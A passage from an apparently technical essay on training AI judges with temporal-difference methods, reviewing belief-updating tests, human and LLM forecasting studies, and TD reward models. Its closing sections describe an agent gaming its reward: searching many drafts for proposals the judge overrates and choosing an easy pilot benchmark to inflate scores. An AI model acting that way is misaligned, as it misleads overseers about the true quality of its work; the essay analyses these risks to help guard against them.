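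Clements also suggested that a negative correlation may come from random scoring error. If a judge scores the pilot a point too high, her score will tend to rise at that stage and fall at the next, even if she weighs the evidence correctly on average.

### Whether changes of mind bring certainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proposed another test for beliefs about yes-or-no questions. It compares how much a person changes her mind with how much more certain she becomes. If π is her probability that the answer is yes, her uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is largest when π is 50% and zero when she is certain. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes in π. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

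In the prompting example, a good pilot brings the probability that the method works to 0.7, so the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The full results then have a 60% chance of raising the probability to 0.9 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.4. The expected movement, which is the average squared change in probability, is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15, so the expected fall in uncertainty is also 0.06.

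The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief changes from π to π′, then

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2π − 1) × (π − π′).

If beliefs form a martingale, the second factor averages zero. The first factor is known before the change, so the product also averages zero. The product is positive when a belief above 50% falls or a belief below 50% rises. Excess movement thus means that beliefs tend to drift back toward 50%.

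One series of beliefs is rarely enough to show whether someone updates correctly. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a correct updater who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07. To exceed that limit in steps of 20 percentage points, she would have to change her belief more than 50 times. A single series has no corresponding lower limit, because a correct updater can approach certainty in many tiny steps.

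The researchers applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal habit. Sports betting prices on the Betfair exchange did better on the test, with movement and uncertainty reduction nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

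The economic forecasters revised their forecasts too gradually, while the geopolitical forecasters revised theirs too much. Human judgment therefore doesn't seem to have one characteristic error that a developer could correct everywhere. The groups differed in their questions, incentives and reporting frequency, any of which might explain the contrast.

Random scoring error could also explain part of the 20%. Augenblick and Rabin say that small errors and rounding have little effect on their measure, but very large errors can raise it substantially. In the prompting example, suppose that each of the first three scores is randomly one point too high or too low on the ten-point scale, and that the replication reveals the truth. On the 0 to 1 scale, expected movement rises from 0.24 to 0.29 and the expected reduction in uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.23, so movement exceeds uncertainty reduction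 by 26% without any error in reasoning.

### Which mistakes each test finds

Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who made specific mistakes when interpreting a series of signals, each correct 75% of the time. The table shows how often three tests detected each mistake in a sample of 100 belief series. The drift test checks whether the average change in belief is zero. Each test was set to give false alarms about 5% of the time.

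| Mistake | Movement test | Correlation with the last revision | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little weight on new signals | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Too much weight on new signals | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Too little weight on earlier beliefs | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Too much weight on earlier beliefs | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starting at 60% when 50% was right | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The movement test was much better at finding the first three mistakes, but Augenblick and Rabin note that a test based on correlation may work better when someone overreacts and corrects herself in the next period. Neither test could detect a wrong starting belief. This is a serious gap for a laboratory because, as the previous section showed, a judge's starting belief can bias what V_1 learns.

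The formula for excess movement also cannot detect errors in revisions that start at 50%, where 2π − 1 is zero. A judge who always moved from 50% to 75%, regardless of the evidence, would pass. So would a judge who said 50% about every study at every stage, since her beliefs would never move and her uncertainty would never fall. She would also pass Nordhaus's test, because she would make no revisions that could be predicted.

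A constant bias is equally hard to detect. If every judge adds one point to the ideal score, the revisions, their correlations and the expected movement all stay the same. The bias raises uncertainty for some scores and lowers it for others, but it doesn't change the expected reduction in uncertainty from one score to the next. To find the bias, the laboratory has to compare the scores with outcomes or with those of a judge who doesn't share it.

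Comparing scores with outcomes isn't enough. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who bases each belief on the latest signal and ignores everything before it. She is well calibrated, meaning that events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. But she keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain, so she fails the movement test badly. Her scores are therefore a poor target for V_1, like those of the forgetful judge in the previous section.

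### Training on revisions that a predictor can anticipate

Predictable revisions are a fault in the judge, but her scores can still be good training targets. Suppose a judge reads a proposal and correctly scores it 4, but at each later stage moves only halfway from her previous score to the ideal estimate. After a good pilot she says 5.5 instead of 7, and after a bad one she says 3 instead of 2. Good pilots occur 40% of the time, so V_1 learns 0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 4, which is correct.

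Her next revision is now predictable. The table assumes that after the replication she again moves only halfway to the ideal estimate. After a good pilot, that estimate stays at 7 on average, so her third score averages 6.25. V_2 learns to predict 6.25 once the pilot result is in, which corrects half of her error before she does.

| Estimate after the pilot | Good pilot | Bad pilot |
|---|---|---|
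| Judge's own score, J_2 | 5.5 | 3 |
| V_2 trained on her next score, J_3 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| V_2 trained on her final score, J_4 | 6.63 | 2.25 |
| Ideal estimate | 7 | 2 |

Overreaction can also be harmless. In the earlier example, the judge scored good pilots too high and bad ones too low, but V_1 was still correct because her errors averaged zero.

Sluggishness causes more error when the first impression is biased. If the sluggish judge had started at 6, she would say 6.5 after a good pilot and 4 after a bad one. V_1 would then learn to predict 5, which is one point too high. The bias in her average score halves at each later stage, to 0.5 after the full results and 0.25 after the replication. A developer who suspects that first impressions are both biased and slow to change has good reason to train on later scores, or to ask someone who never gave a first impression.

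### Judgments made in seconds and minutes

These calculations assume that an early judgment contains useful information about a later one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected quick and considered judgments from the same people to see whether a model could predict the considered judgments from the quick ones. A considered judgment can take hours, so the researchers hoped to train on many quick judgments and only a few considered ones.

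Participants did two tasks. In the Fermi task, they estimated, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a political statement was true and could search the web. In both tasks, they answered with a probability and tried to minimize its squared error.

For a Fermi question, each person had 15 seconds to give a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 seconds to reach a slow one. For Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People could finish early, so a "slow" judgment sometimes took less than half a minute. Most participants were volunteers recruited through social media.

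| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions or statements | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Average number answered per person | 12.9 | 6.4 |
| Median number answered per person | 5 | 5 |

Everyone who gave a fast judgment also gave a slow one, so the researchers created the scarcity they wanted to study by hiding some of the later judgments from the training data. Under light masking, 60% of person-question pairs lost both the medium and slow judgments, and another 30% lost only the slow one. Under heavy masking, the figures were 90% and 7%, which left slow judgments in 3% of the pairs.

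The models then predicted a particular person's slow judgment, not whether the statement was true. The table gives mean squared errors. The hierarchical regression pooled all judgments about a question, regardless of who made them. SVD (singular value decomposition) is a standard method for recommending films or songs from other people's ratings.

| Model | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, no masking | Politifact, heavy |
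|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

On the Fermi questions, the best model reduced the error by 29% compared with always guessing 50%. With heavy masking, which removed nearly all the slow judgments, SVD still reduced it by 19%, about two-thirds as much. This is mildly encouraging for training on early judgments, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the few remaining slow judgments, so it doesn't show how much the fast and medium ones contributed. The gains on Politifact were much smaller, at 10% without masking and 7% with heavy masking.

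Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. They suggested tasks that need more research and in which each bit of extra work improves the answer a little.

Differences between people were also hard to separate from noise. The data could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally accurate, which left little for a model of individuals to learn. Many answers carried little information because the questions were either so easy that people were nearly certain or so hard that they stayed near 50%. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models couldn't learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it difficult. The researchers tried several language models but had trouble training them on so little data without overfitting.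 Better pretrained models might now learn more from the same questions.

The study also didn't test TD training. Every model was meant to predict slow judgments and used the earlier ones as additional data. Ought, the research group that worked with Evans on the study, describes the quick judgments as "noisy labels" on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*. A TD experiment would train a model to predict the judgment that follows the fast one, then compare its forecasts of slow judgments with those of a model trained directly on slow judgments.

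The published data would allow that comparison, though the gap between fast and slow judgments may be too small to distinguish the methods. People's fast judgments were often 50%, and they then became more confident in one direction or the other, which is how correct beliefs would change as people learned more. The movement test is uninformative for these judgments, because any revision from 50% passes.

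### Reasons to report a change of mind slowly

People may revise their judgments too little because others are watching. Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, notes that scoring a forecaster against reality takes a long time. Observers can judge her sooner, and with less influence from luck, by comparing her forecast with what she believes later. TD learning has the same appeal. But a forecaster who knows about the comparison can make her record look better by revising her stated forecast less.

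In Christiano's example, Bob says in January that a summer recession is 75% likely, but by February he believes the chance is 50%. If he says so, his January forecast immediately looks bad. If he stays near 75%, there is still an even chance that a recession will make him look wiser than Alice, who says 50%. He might compromise on 70%, and an observer should then expect his number to keep falling.

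A simple formula shows how the drift arises. Suppose Bob chooses a report r to minimize

(r − 0.5)² + 4 × (r − previous report)²,

so that he cares about both accuracy and consistency, but more about consistency. He reports 70% in February. If he learns nothing more, he reports 66% in March and about 63% in April, although his belief has been 50% all along. Nordhaus's test would find a strong positive correlation in such reports.

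The TD rule doesn't have this problem by itself, because it changes only the earlier estimate and treats the later one as fixed. But a person whose reputation depends on the gap between her earlier and later judgments can close it by changing either one. A laboratory can train V_1 on a judge's later scores without giving her any reason to distort them, as long as it doesn't also rate her by how well her first scores matched them.

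Christiano considered three remedies. Observers could stop treating a change of mind as direct evidence about someone's ability and instead judge all of the person's forecasts together. They could explicitly predict how other people's stated views will change, though Christiano thought this wouldn't work. They could also disapprove of updating too slowly, but he was wary of this because people who expect criticism for small revisions may stop revising altogether.

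Some people who had done nothing wrong would also face disapproval. Suppose that if a recession is coming, there is a 1% chance each day that a clear sign of it will appear. A forecaster who starts at 75% and sees no sign should be at about 60% after 69 days and 43% after 138 days. Her forecast falls a little every day, exactly as Bob's would if he were protecting his reputation. But hers could have jumped to 100% on any day, and those rare jumps balance the many small falls. Only a large collection of her forecasts could show that she was updating correctly.

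The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Bob's real fault is dishonesty, since Bob has already changed his mind and is misreporting what he believes. He thought ignoring changes of mind would throw away useful information, and other people would punish the changes anyway. If observers also punished small revisions, Bob would make vaguer statements and try to hide his record. Mowshowitz preferred to reward forecasters only through a mathematical score or a prediction market, and to build a culture that values honesty enough to dismiss people who misreport their beliefs.

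Part of this disagreement is about which cases are typical. Christiano expected the incentive to produce mostly unconscious bias, and dismissing liars wouldn't help with a judge who sincerely believes scores that change too slowly. A mathematical scoring rule could help with both lying and unconscious bias, since it rewards accuracy whatever the cause of the error. With squared error, reporting 70% while believing 50% raises the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.29. A judge with a reputation to protect might accept this fairly small increase.

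A score of this kind also needs an outcome to compare against, and U may never be observed. The laboratory could instead score the pilot judge against the final judgment, if a different person makes that judgment. It could also have a new judge score the pilot, using the full record except the earlier scores. She would have no earlier score to defend, but she might be generally more or less lenient than the first judge. To measure that difference, the laboratory would need some studies that both judges had scored.

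## How AI judges revise their judgments, and what training them this way achieves

A language model can score thousands of proposals in a day, so researchers can test how an AI judge revises its scores far more easily than they can test how people revise theirs. This also makes it tempting to use the model's later scores as training targets for its earlier ones.

### Revisions while a model reasons

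He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models' beliefs drift in a predictable direction as the models reason. For each question, they compared the probability b expressed before a step of reasoning with the change Δb after it, and fitted the line

Δb = β₀ + M × b + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If beliefs form a martingale, the current belief doesn't predict the direction of the next revision, and M is zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

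The results cover six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, two forecasting sites. The value-laden questions came from posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. For paper review, a model read a conference submission's abstract and reviews, then decided whether to accept it.

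The table gives the average slopes for models that reasoned step by step on their own. The last column is an illustration that assumes the same slope at every step.

| Domain | Average slope per step | Gap between two beliefs that start 0.20 apart, after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.29 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.46 |
| Value-laden questions | 0.103 | 0.53 |

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Debate between two copies of a model seemed to help with forecasting, where none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

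GPT-4o scored the other models' beliefs by reading their reasoning. It was told to give its own probability after each step, as an independent observer, so the slopes partly measure how far one-sided reasoning sways a reader. Random scoring error is unlikely to explain positive slopes because, as with human judges, it lowers the slope by making revisions tend to reverse. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions and each score has an independent error of 0.05, a perfect reasoner would show a slope of about −0.06.

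However, a positive slope doesn't show which judgment is wrong. Suppose a model first gives two kinds of proposals 60% and 40%, then moves to 80% and 20%. The slope is the same whatever the true rates are. If the true rates are 80% and 20%, the first judgments were too close to 50%, and training them toward the later ones would improve them. If the true rates are 60% and 40%, the same training would make good judgments worse.

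He and colleagues therefore compared the slopes with Brier scores, the mean squared errors of probability forecasts. A model that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. When models reasoned alone about forecasting questions, a slope near zero went with a score slightly better than that, and a slope of 0.04 went with a worse one. This suggests that the later judgments were often too extreme.

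They describe the link as causal, but their evidence is a correlation across setups, even with controls for domain, model and prompt. They also say they did not demonstrate the link for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. Reasoning still moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so the drift is a reason to check the later judgments rather than discard them.

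### Confidence without new evidence

An AI judge may make its second judgment after a pilot, or after only more thought about the same proposal. More thought can still help. Samuel's checkers program gained information by searching ahead from the current position, and a judge that works through a proposal may find a flaw it had missed. But a model can also produce more arguments for its first impression and become more confident without good reason.

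Suppose the laboratory receives two kinds of proposals equally often, with methods that work 60% and 40% of the time. The model's first scores are 6 and 4, which are correct. It then reasons for ten steps, and each step moves its score 10% further from 5. The scores become 7.6 and 2.4, and a predictor V_1 trained on them will learn to give those scores. The mean squared error rises from 24 for the first scores to about 26.5, which is worse than the 25 from giving every proposal a 5. The average score stays at 5, so a test for average drift doesn't detect the change.

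A laboratory can separate the effects of reasoning and evidence by collecting one score right after the first reading, another after longer reasoning about the same proposal, and a third after the pilot. If the second score predicts final judgments no better than the first, training V_1 on it has no benefit, but the third score could still be a good target.

### Revisions when evidence arrives

He and colleagues studied only internal reasoning and left the response to new outside evidence for future work. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave models new evidence at every turn of a conversation. In the simplest task, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicted each next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after t flips is

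(1 + number of heads) / (2 + t),

so six heads in eight flips give 7/10.

The researchers tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models usually revised their judgments in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%. A laboratory therefore can't assume that replacing a small judge with a larger one will fix its revisions, since the larger one may err in the opposite direction.

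In another task, the models had to use a user's film ratings to identify which of four types the user was, then predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. An AI judge might similarly recognize that a pilot was badly run and still fail to lower its score enough.

When the models judged social conflicts described by one party, they also favoured that party more if they had been talking with that person than if they had only read the same account. So the pilot judge should probably not be the model instance that has been discussing the study with its author.

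The result was more extreme in poker. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) found that Llama-3.1-70B revised its beliefs about an opponent's cards three to six times too much. The size and direction of its revisions were almost uncorrelated with those of correct Bayesian updates (about 0.06). *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that updates in games were roughly Bayesian in early rounds but got worse over long interactions.

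In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found some evidence that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. They tested models that had only been through pretraining, and elicited the prior, the strength of the evidence and the updated belief in separate conversations. This is easier than a long exchange, where early mistakes stay in the record.

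He et al. and Samanta et al. tested models released in 2024 or 2025, so the size of the errors they found may not carry over to newer judges. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) later compared models across families and release years, and still found inaccurate updating in both of its test environments. Acting on the models' beliefs cut success rates by at least 30% compared with a correct Bayesian procedure. The gap was substantially smaller when the models could reason before answering, which suggests that reasoning is more useful when there is new evidence.

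### Whether repeated answers settle

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied a case with no new evidence. They asked a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with its previous answers in view, and recorded the probability it gave each option. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

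The settled answers were less accurate on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The model was right 78% of the time when asked once and 50% when the researchers used its long run of answers. The unusual prompt may have caused much of that drop. Accuracy returned to 78% when the prompt also included five answers from separate, ordinary runs.

The researchers then trained the model to bring its early answers closer to its later ones. For each training example, they chose two of the first six answers and used the probabilities from the later one as a fixed target for the earlier one. This is bootstrapping across one or more steps, but the sequence doesn't end in a true outcome.

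Training greatly reduced the drift in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The table shows how Llama's accuracy and calibration changed. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better. The trained model also had one or five sample answers in its prompt.

| | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, TinyMMLU | Calibration error, CommonsenseQA | Calibration error, TinyMMLU |
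|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once, no extra training | 78.0% | 61.2% | 0.107 | 0.246 |
| Trained, one sample answer | 78.0% | 62.3% | 0.114 | 0.123 |
| Trained, five sample answers | 77.0% | 62.2% | 0.067 | 0.157 |

Accuracy barely changed. Calibration improved in most of these comparisons, though on a third benchmark the version with one sample answer was worse calibrated than asking once (0.194 against 0.125). Kim and colleagues say that their method stabilizes beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct. An overconfident model can benefit from learning how much its own answers vary, but a model that is consistently wrong about a question will only learn to reach the same wrong answer sooner.

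### Reward models trained on later scores

In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied TD learning to process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. One baseline learned from labels that marked each step correct or incorrect, and another learned only from labels on complete solutions. The TD version learned from a target that combined a reward for the step with the model's own score for a later step.

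The researchers first used each model to pick the best of many solutions that another model had written, so all the judges chose from the same candidates. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

| How the judge learned | Best of 128 | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions only | 52.0% | 54.8% |
| Step labels | 53.4% | 56.2% |
| TD, one step ahead | 54.2% | 58.4% |
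| TD, two steps ahead | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| TD, three steps ahead | 54.2% | 56.8% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 6.6% is relative, and it compares one-step TD with the weakest baseline. Against the judge trained on step labels, the gain is 2.2 percentage points, or 11 problems, and it almost disappears with two-step or three-step TD. The TD version also adjusted rewards for step length, which the baseline didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping. With judges built on a Llama model, TD did slightly better than step labels at 1,024 candidates and slightly worse at 128.

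TD training made the scores smoother, reducing the average gap between a step's score and its TD target from 0.281 to 0.174. But the training directly minimizes that gap, so the reduction is weak evidence of a better judge.

Zhang and colleagues then used the judges' scores as rewards to train eight language models on 2,500 problems. Their full method gave a weight of 0.2 to the TD judge's score and 0.8 to the score from a program that checks the final answer. Performance fell when they gave the judge more weight. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. The fourth column reports an ablation labelled "w/ PRM", which appears to reward the model with the TD judge's scores alone.

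| Model being trained | Before training | Step-label judge alone | TD judge alone | Answer check alone | TD judge and answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 23.3 | 23.8 |
| GLM4-9B | 36.8 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 41.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 73.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.1 | 35.1 | 35.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
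| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.5 | 45.6 | 27.5 | 44.9 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 39.2 | 46.4 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 64.1 | 67.4 |

The combination beat the answer check alone for all eight models, but some of the gains depend on very few problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the 2.7-point gain comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where the combination solved four more than the answer check alone.

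These results give little support to TD training in particular. The table has no column for a step-label judge combined with the answer check, so any process judge might have produced the same gain. Without the answer check, the TD judge did worse than the step-label judge for four models, better for three and equally well for one. It also left four models less accurate than before training. Giving verified answers a weight of 0.8 seems to have mattered more than how the judge learned.

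Successor scores improved early judgments more in a study from Meta. A standard reward model learns from pairs of complete responses labeled to show which is better, and its scores for unfinished responses are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, added two terms to the training loss. One moves the score at each token toward the model's score for the complete response, as in Monte Carlo learning, and the other moves it toward the score at the next token, as in TD learning.

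The table shows how often three of the models picked the better response after reading half or all of each response. The baseline used the same starting model and preference data, without the added terms.

| Reward model | Half read, baseline | Half read, with added terms | All read, baseline | All read, with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
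| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The early judgments improved a lot, especially in the largest model, while the final ones stayed the same. TD learning should do this when the final judgment is already good. The main results use both terms, so they don't show how much the TD term contributed.

The target for an unfinished response is the model's own final score, because the true reward is unknown. Nikulkov notes that this requires the final score to be unbiased. The preference labels keep the final score roughly in line with the people or models who supplied them, but if those labelers share a preference for, say, long answers, that bias will pass to every earlier score.

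### Feedback after every turn or at the end

*Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* (Lin, Lubis and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback during a conversation with feedback after it. The method improves a model's written instructions without changing its weights. One language model comments on ten conversations, and another uses the comments to rewrite the instructions.

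In the end-of-dialogue version, the first model comments once on the whole conversation. In the turn-by-turn version, it predicts after every turn how the user will feel next and whether the conversation will succeed, and suggests an improvement. It then summarizes these comments. The researchers also tried a version called replay, in which the rewriting model receives instructions and feedback from earlier rounds.

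One task was to write database queries for users who reveal what they want a little at a time. The other was to find and book things such as hotels and trains. The table averages results over five language models.

| Method | Database queries correct | Bookings and searches successful |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 33.3% | 42.0% |
| End-of-dialogue feedback | 38.8% | 56.5% |
| Turn-by-turn feedback | 40.8% | 57.5% |
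| Turn-by-turn feedback with replay | 47.7% | 61.9% |

Turn-by-turn feedback gained only one or two percentage points over end-of-dialogue feedback. In the booking task, it made learning faster and steadier at first, but Lin and colleagues report that the final results were comparable. Replay produced a larger gain, but these tables don't include end-of-dialogue feedback with replay, so that gain isn't evidence that judging each turn helps.

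The analogy with TD learning is also loose. The model that comments doesn't learn from its own next prediction, and the summary still comes after the conversation ends. In every round, the researchers tested two new sets of instructions on separate conversations and kept the more successful one. Real task results therefore corrected the feedback throughout, except in a third task on medical questions, where expert ratings did.

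### Forecasters trained on outcomes

Forecasting would be a natural test of TD learning, because a forecaster can estimate the same event on several dates as news arrives. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model on such sequences, but it uses the Monte Carlo approach, rewarding the forecast at every date according to the final outcome. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also uses final outcomes, training Qwen3-32B on resolved events. The model makes four forecasts for each event, and the training rewards those that score better than the average of the four.

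These projects have less reason to bootstrap than a laboratory waiting for replications. They can get plenty of final outcomes without waiting by training on questions that have already resolved, as long as they keep later information from the model.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses a training loss that combines the Brier score on known outcomes with a penalty for moving far from an earlier estimate and another for logically inconsistent probabilities. Synthetic questions, which have no outcomes, affect only the two penalties. A laboratory could similarly use its unreplicated studies to make the scores at different stages consistent, while relying on its replicated studies to make them accurate.

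### When one model supplies both the prediction and the target

If the same language model scores a study before and after the pilot, it can make the same error both times. Like a constant bias shared by human judges, that error doesn't affect the revisions, so training can make the two scores agree perfectly without reducing the error.

In the prompting example, the ideal estimate is 4 after reading and 7 or 2 after the pilot. If the model adds two points to any study with a confidently written proposal, it gives 6 after reading and 9 or 4 after the pilot. Since 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6, its scores form a martingale even though each is two points too high, and the revision tests for human judges would not detect the error.

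Logical consistency checks can also miss inaccurate probabilities. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a forecaster more consistent on most such checks, though less so on questions and their negations. But a model that gives a method a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of failing is consistent even if such methods work only 40% of the time.

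Using several AI judges helps only as far as their errors differ. If m judges have errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / m].

If each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ = 2 and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the average error of ten judges has a standard deviation of 1.6. It would be about 0.6 if their errors were independent. Adding more judges would not bring it below about 1.55. Models trained on similar text, or on one another's output, may well have correlated errors.

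Agreement between judges doesn't reveal the size of ρ. In the Martingale Score experiments, GPT-4o's belief scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other language models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated at most 20 problems. He et al. take this as evidence against judge bias. The agreement does make it less likely that the scores reflect a quirk of GPT-4o alone, but judges would agree whether they were accurate or all swayed by the same confident prose.

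The laboratory can detect the shared error by comparing scores with replications. It should group finished studies by a feature that might sway the judges, such as confident writing, and check whether the average error in each group is near zero. If outcomes vary as much as in the prompting example, a two-point bias is twice its standard error after 24 replications of confidently written proposals. Correlating two judges' errors would be misleading, because even ideal judges' errors would correlate perfectly. Both would give a 4 to a study whose true value turns out to be 0 or 10, so both would be 4 points too high or 6 too low.

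The laboratory can also score probabilities with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives honest forecasts the best expected score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that different proper rules can still give a model different training signals from limited data. The biased judge above, which gives a probability of 60% when the true one is 40%, has an expected Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50%.

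The warning sign to watch for during training is a TD error that keeps falling while accuracy on replicated studies does not improve. The laboratory should keep those studies out of the training data and choose ones whose results came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, or the model may remember them. Someone other than the model should decide whether the replications succeeded. If the same model reads the replication report and gives the final judgment, J_T, the same error can affect both its earlier judgments and J_T, and the comparison will again look like agreement.

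## What changes when an AI agent is trained to score well with the judges

Replications show how accurate V_1 is on past studies, but once V_1's score becomes the assistant's reward, the assistant may learn to write proposals that V_1 overrates. This can happen even if V_1's errors average zero, because training favours the proposals that score highest, including those V_1 scores too high by mistake.

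### Choosing the highest score

Suppose an agent can take any of ten equally good actions. A judge scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Each score is right on average, but an agent that takes the top-scored action picks the one with the largest error. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the judge overrates the chosen action by about 0.15 on average.

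| Number of equally good actions | Average overrating of the top-scored one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

The overrating does no harm here, because the actions are all equally good. If true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of ten scores is on average 0.22 above the mean. Half of that gap is error and half is real, so choosing by score still finds better actions. The judge could correct the exaggeration by halving each score's distance from the mean. An ideal estimate already includes this correction, so ordinary noise is fairly manageable.

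### Searching for what the judge overrates

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose V_1 scores 999 proposals in 1,000 correctly and gives the other one a 10 when it deserves a 2. Its scores are too high by only 0.008 points on average. But if no other proposal scores 10, an agent that drafts many proposals and submits the one with the highest score will often submit the bad one.

| Drafts per submission | Chance of submitting a proposal that V_1 overrates by 8 points |
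|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Christiano models the overseer as a Bayesian with more information than the agent, but he objects to his own model because the agent may search for actions that the overseer would overrate. If it does, she is no longer better informed than the agent about the particular action it chose, even if she knows more about prompting methods in general.

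The agent doesn't need to intend this. Training strengthens whatever scored well, so it can lead the agent to exploit a flaw in V_1 that neither the agent nor the overseer has noticed. Telling the overseer that the assistant wrote 5,000 drafts would help her discount ordinary noise, but it wouldn't show her where the flaw is. She could find this flaw by replicating the chosen proposals, but further training would then favour proposals that exploit another one.

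### Shaping the evidence that later judges see

Later judgments should catch some of these mistakes, but rewarding an agent based on those judgments gives it a reason to influence the evidence. Suppose the assistant can choose the pilot's benchmark. An easy benchmark raises the share of pilots with good results from 70% to 90% among methods that work, and from 20% to 80% among those that don't.

The assistant's choice leaves the share of methods that work at 40% but raises the share of good pilots to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 84%. A pilot judge who doesn't notice the change still gives 7 after a good pilot and 2 after a bad one, so her average score rises from 4 to 6.2.

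If she knew about the easy benchmark, she would give about 4.3 after a good pilot and 2.5 after a bad one, and her average score would again be 4. By the tower property, the assistant can't raise the average score a judge gives through its choice of benchmark if she knows about that choice and interprets the results correctly.

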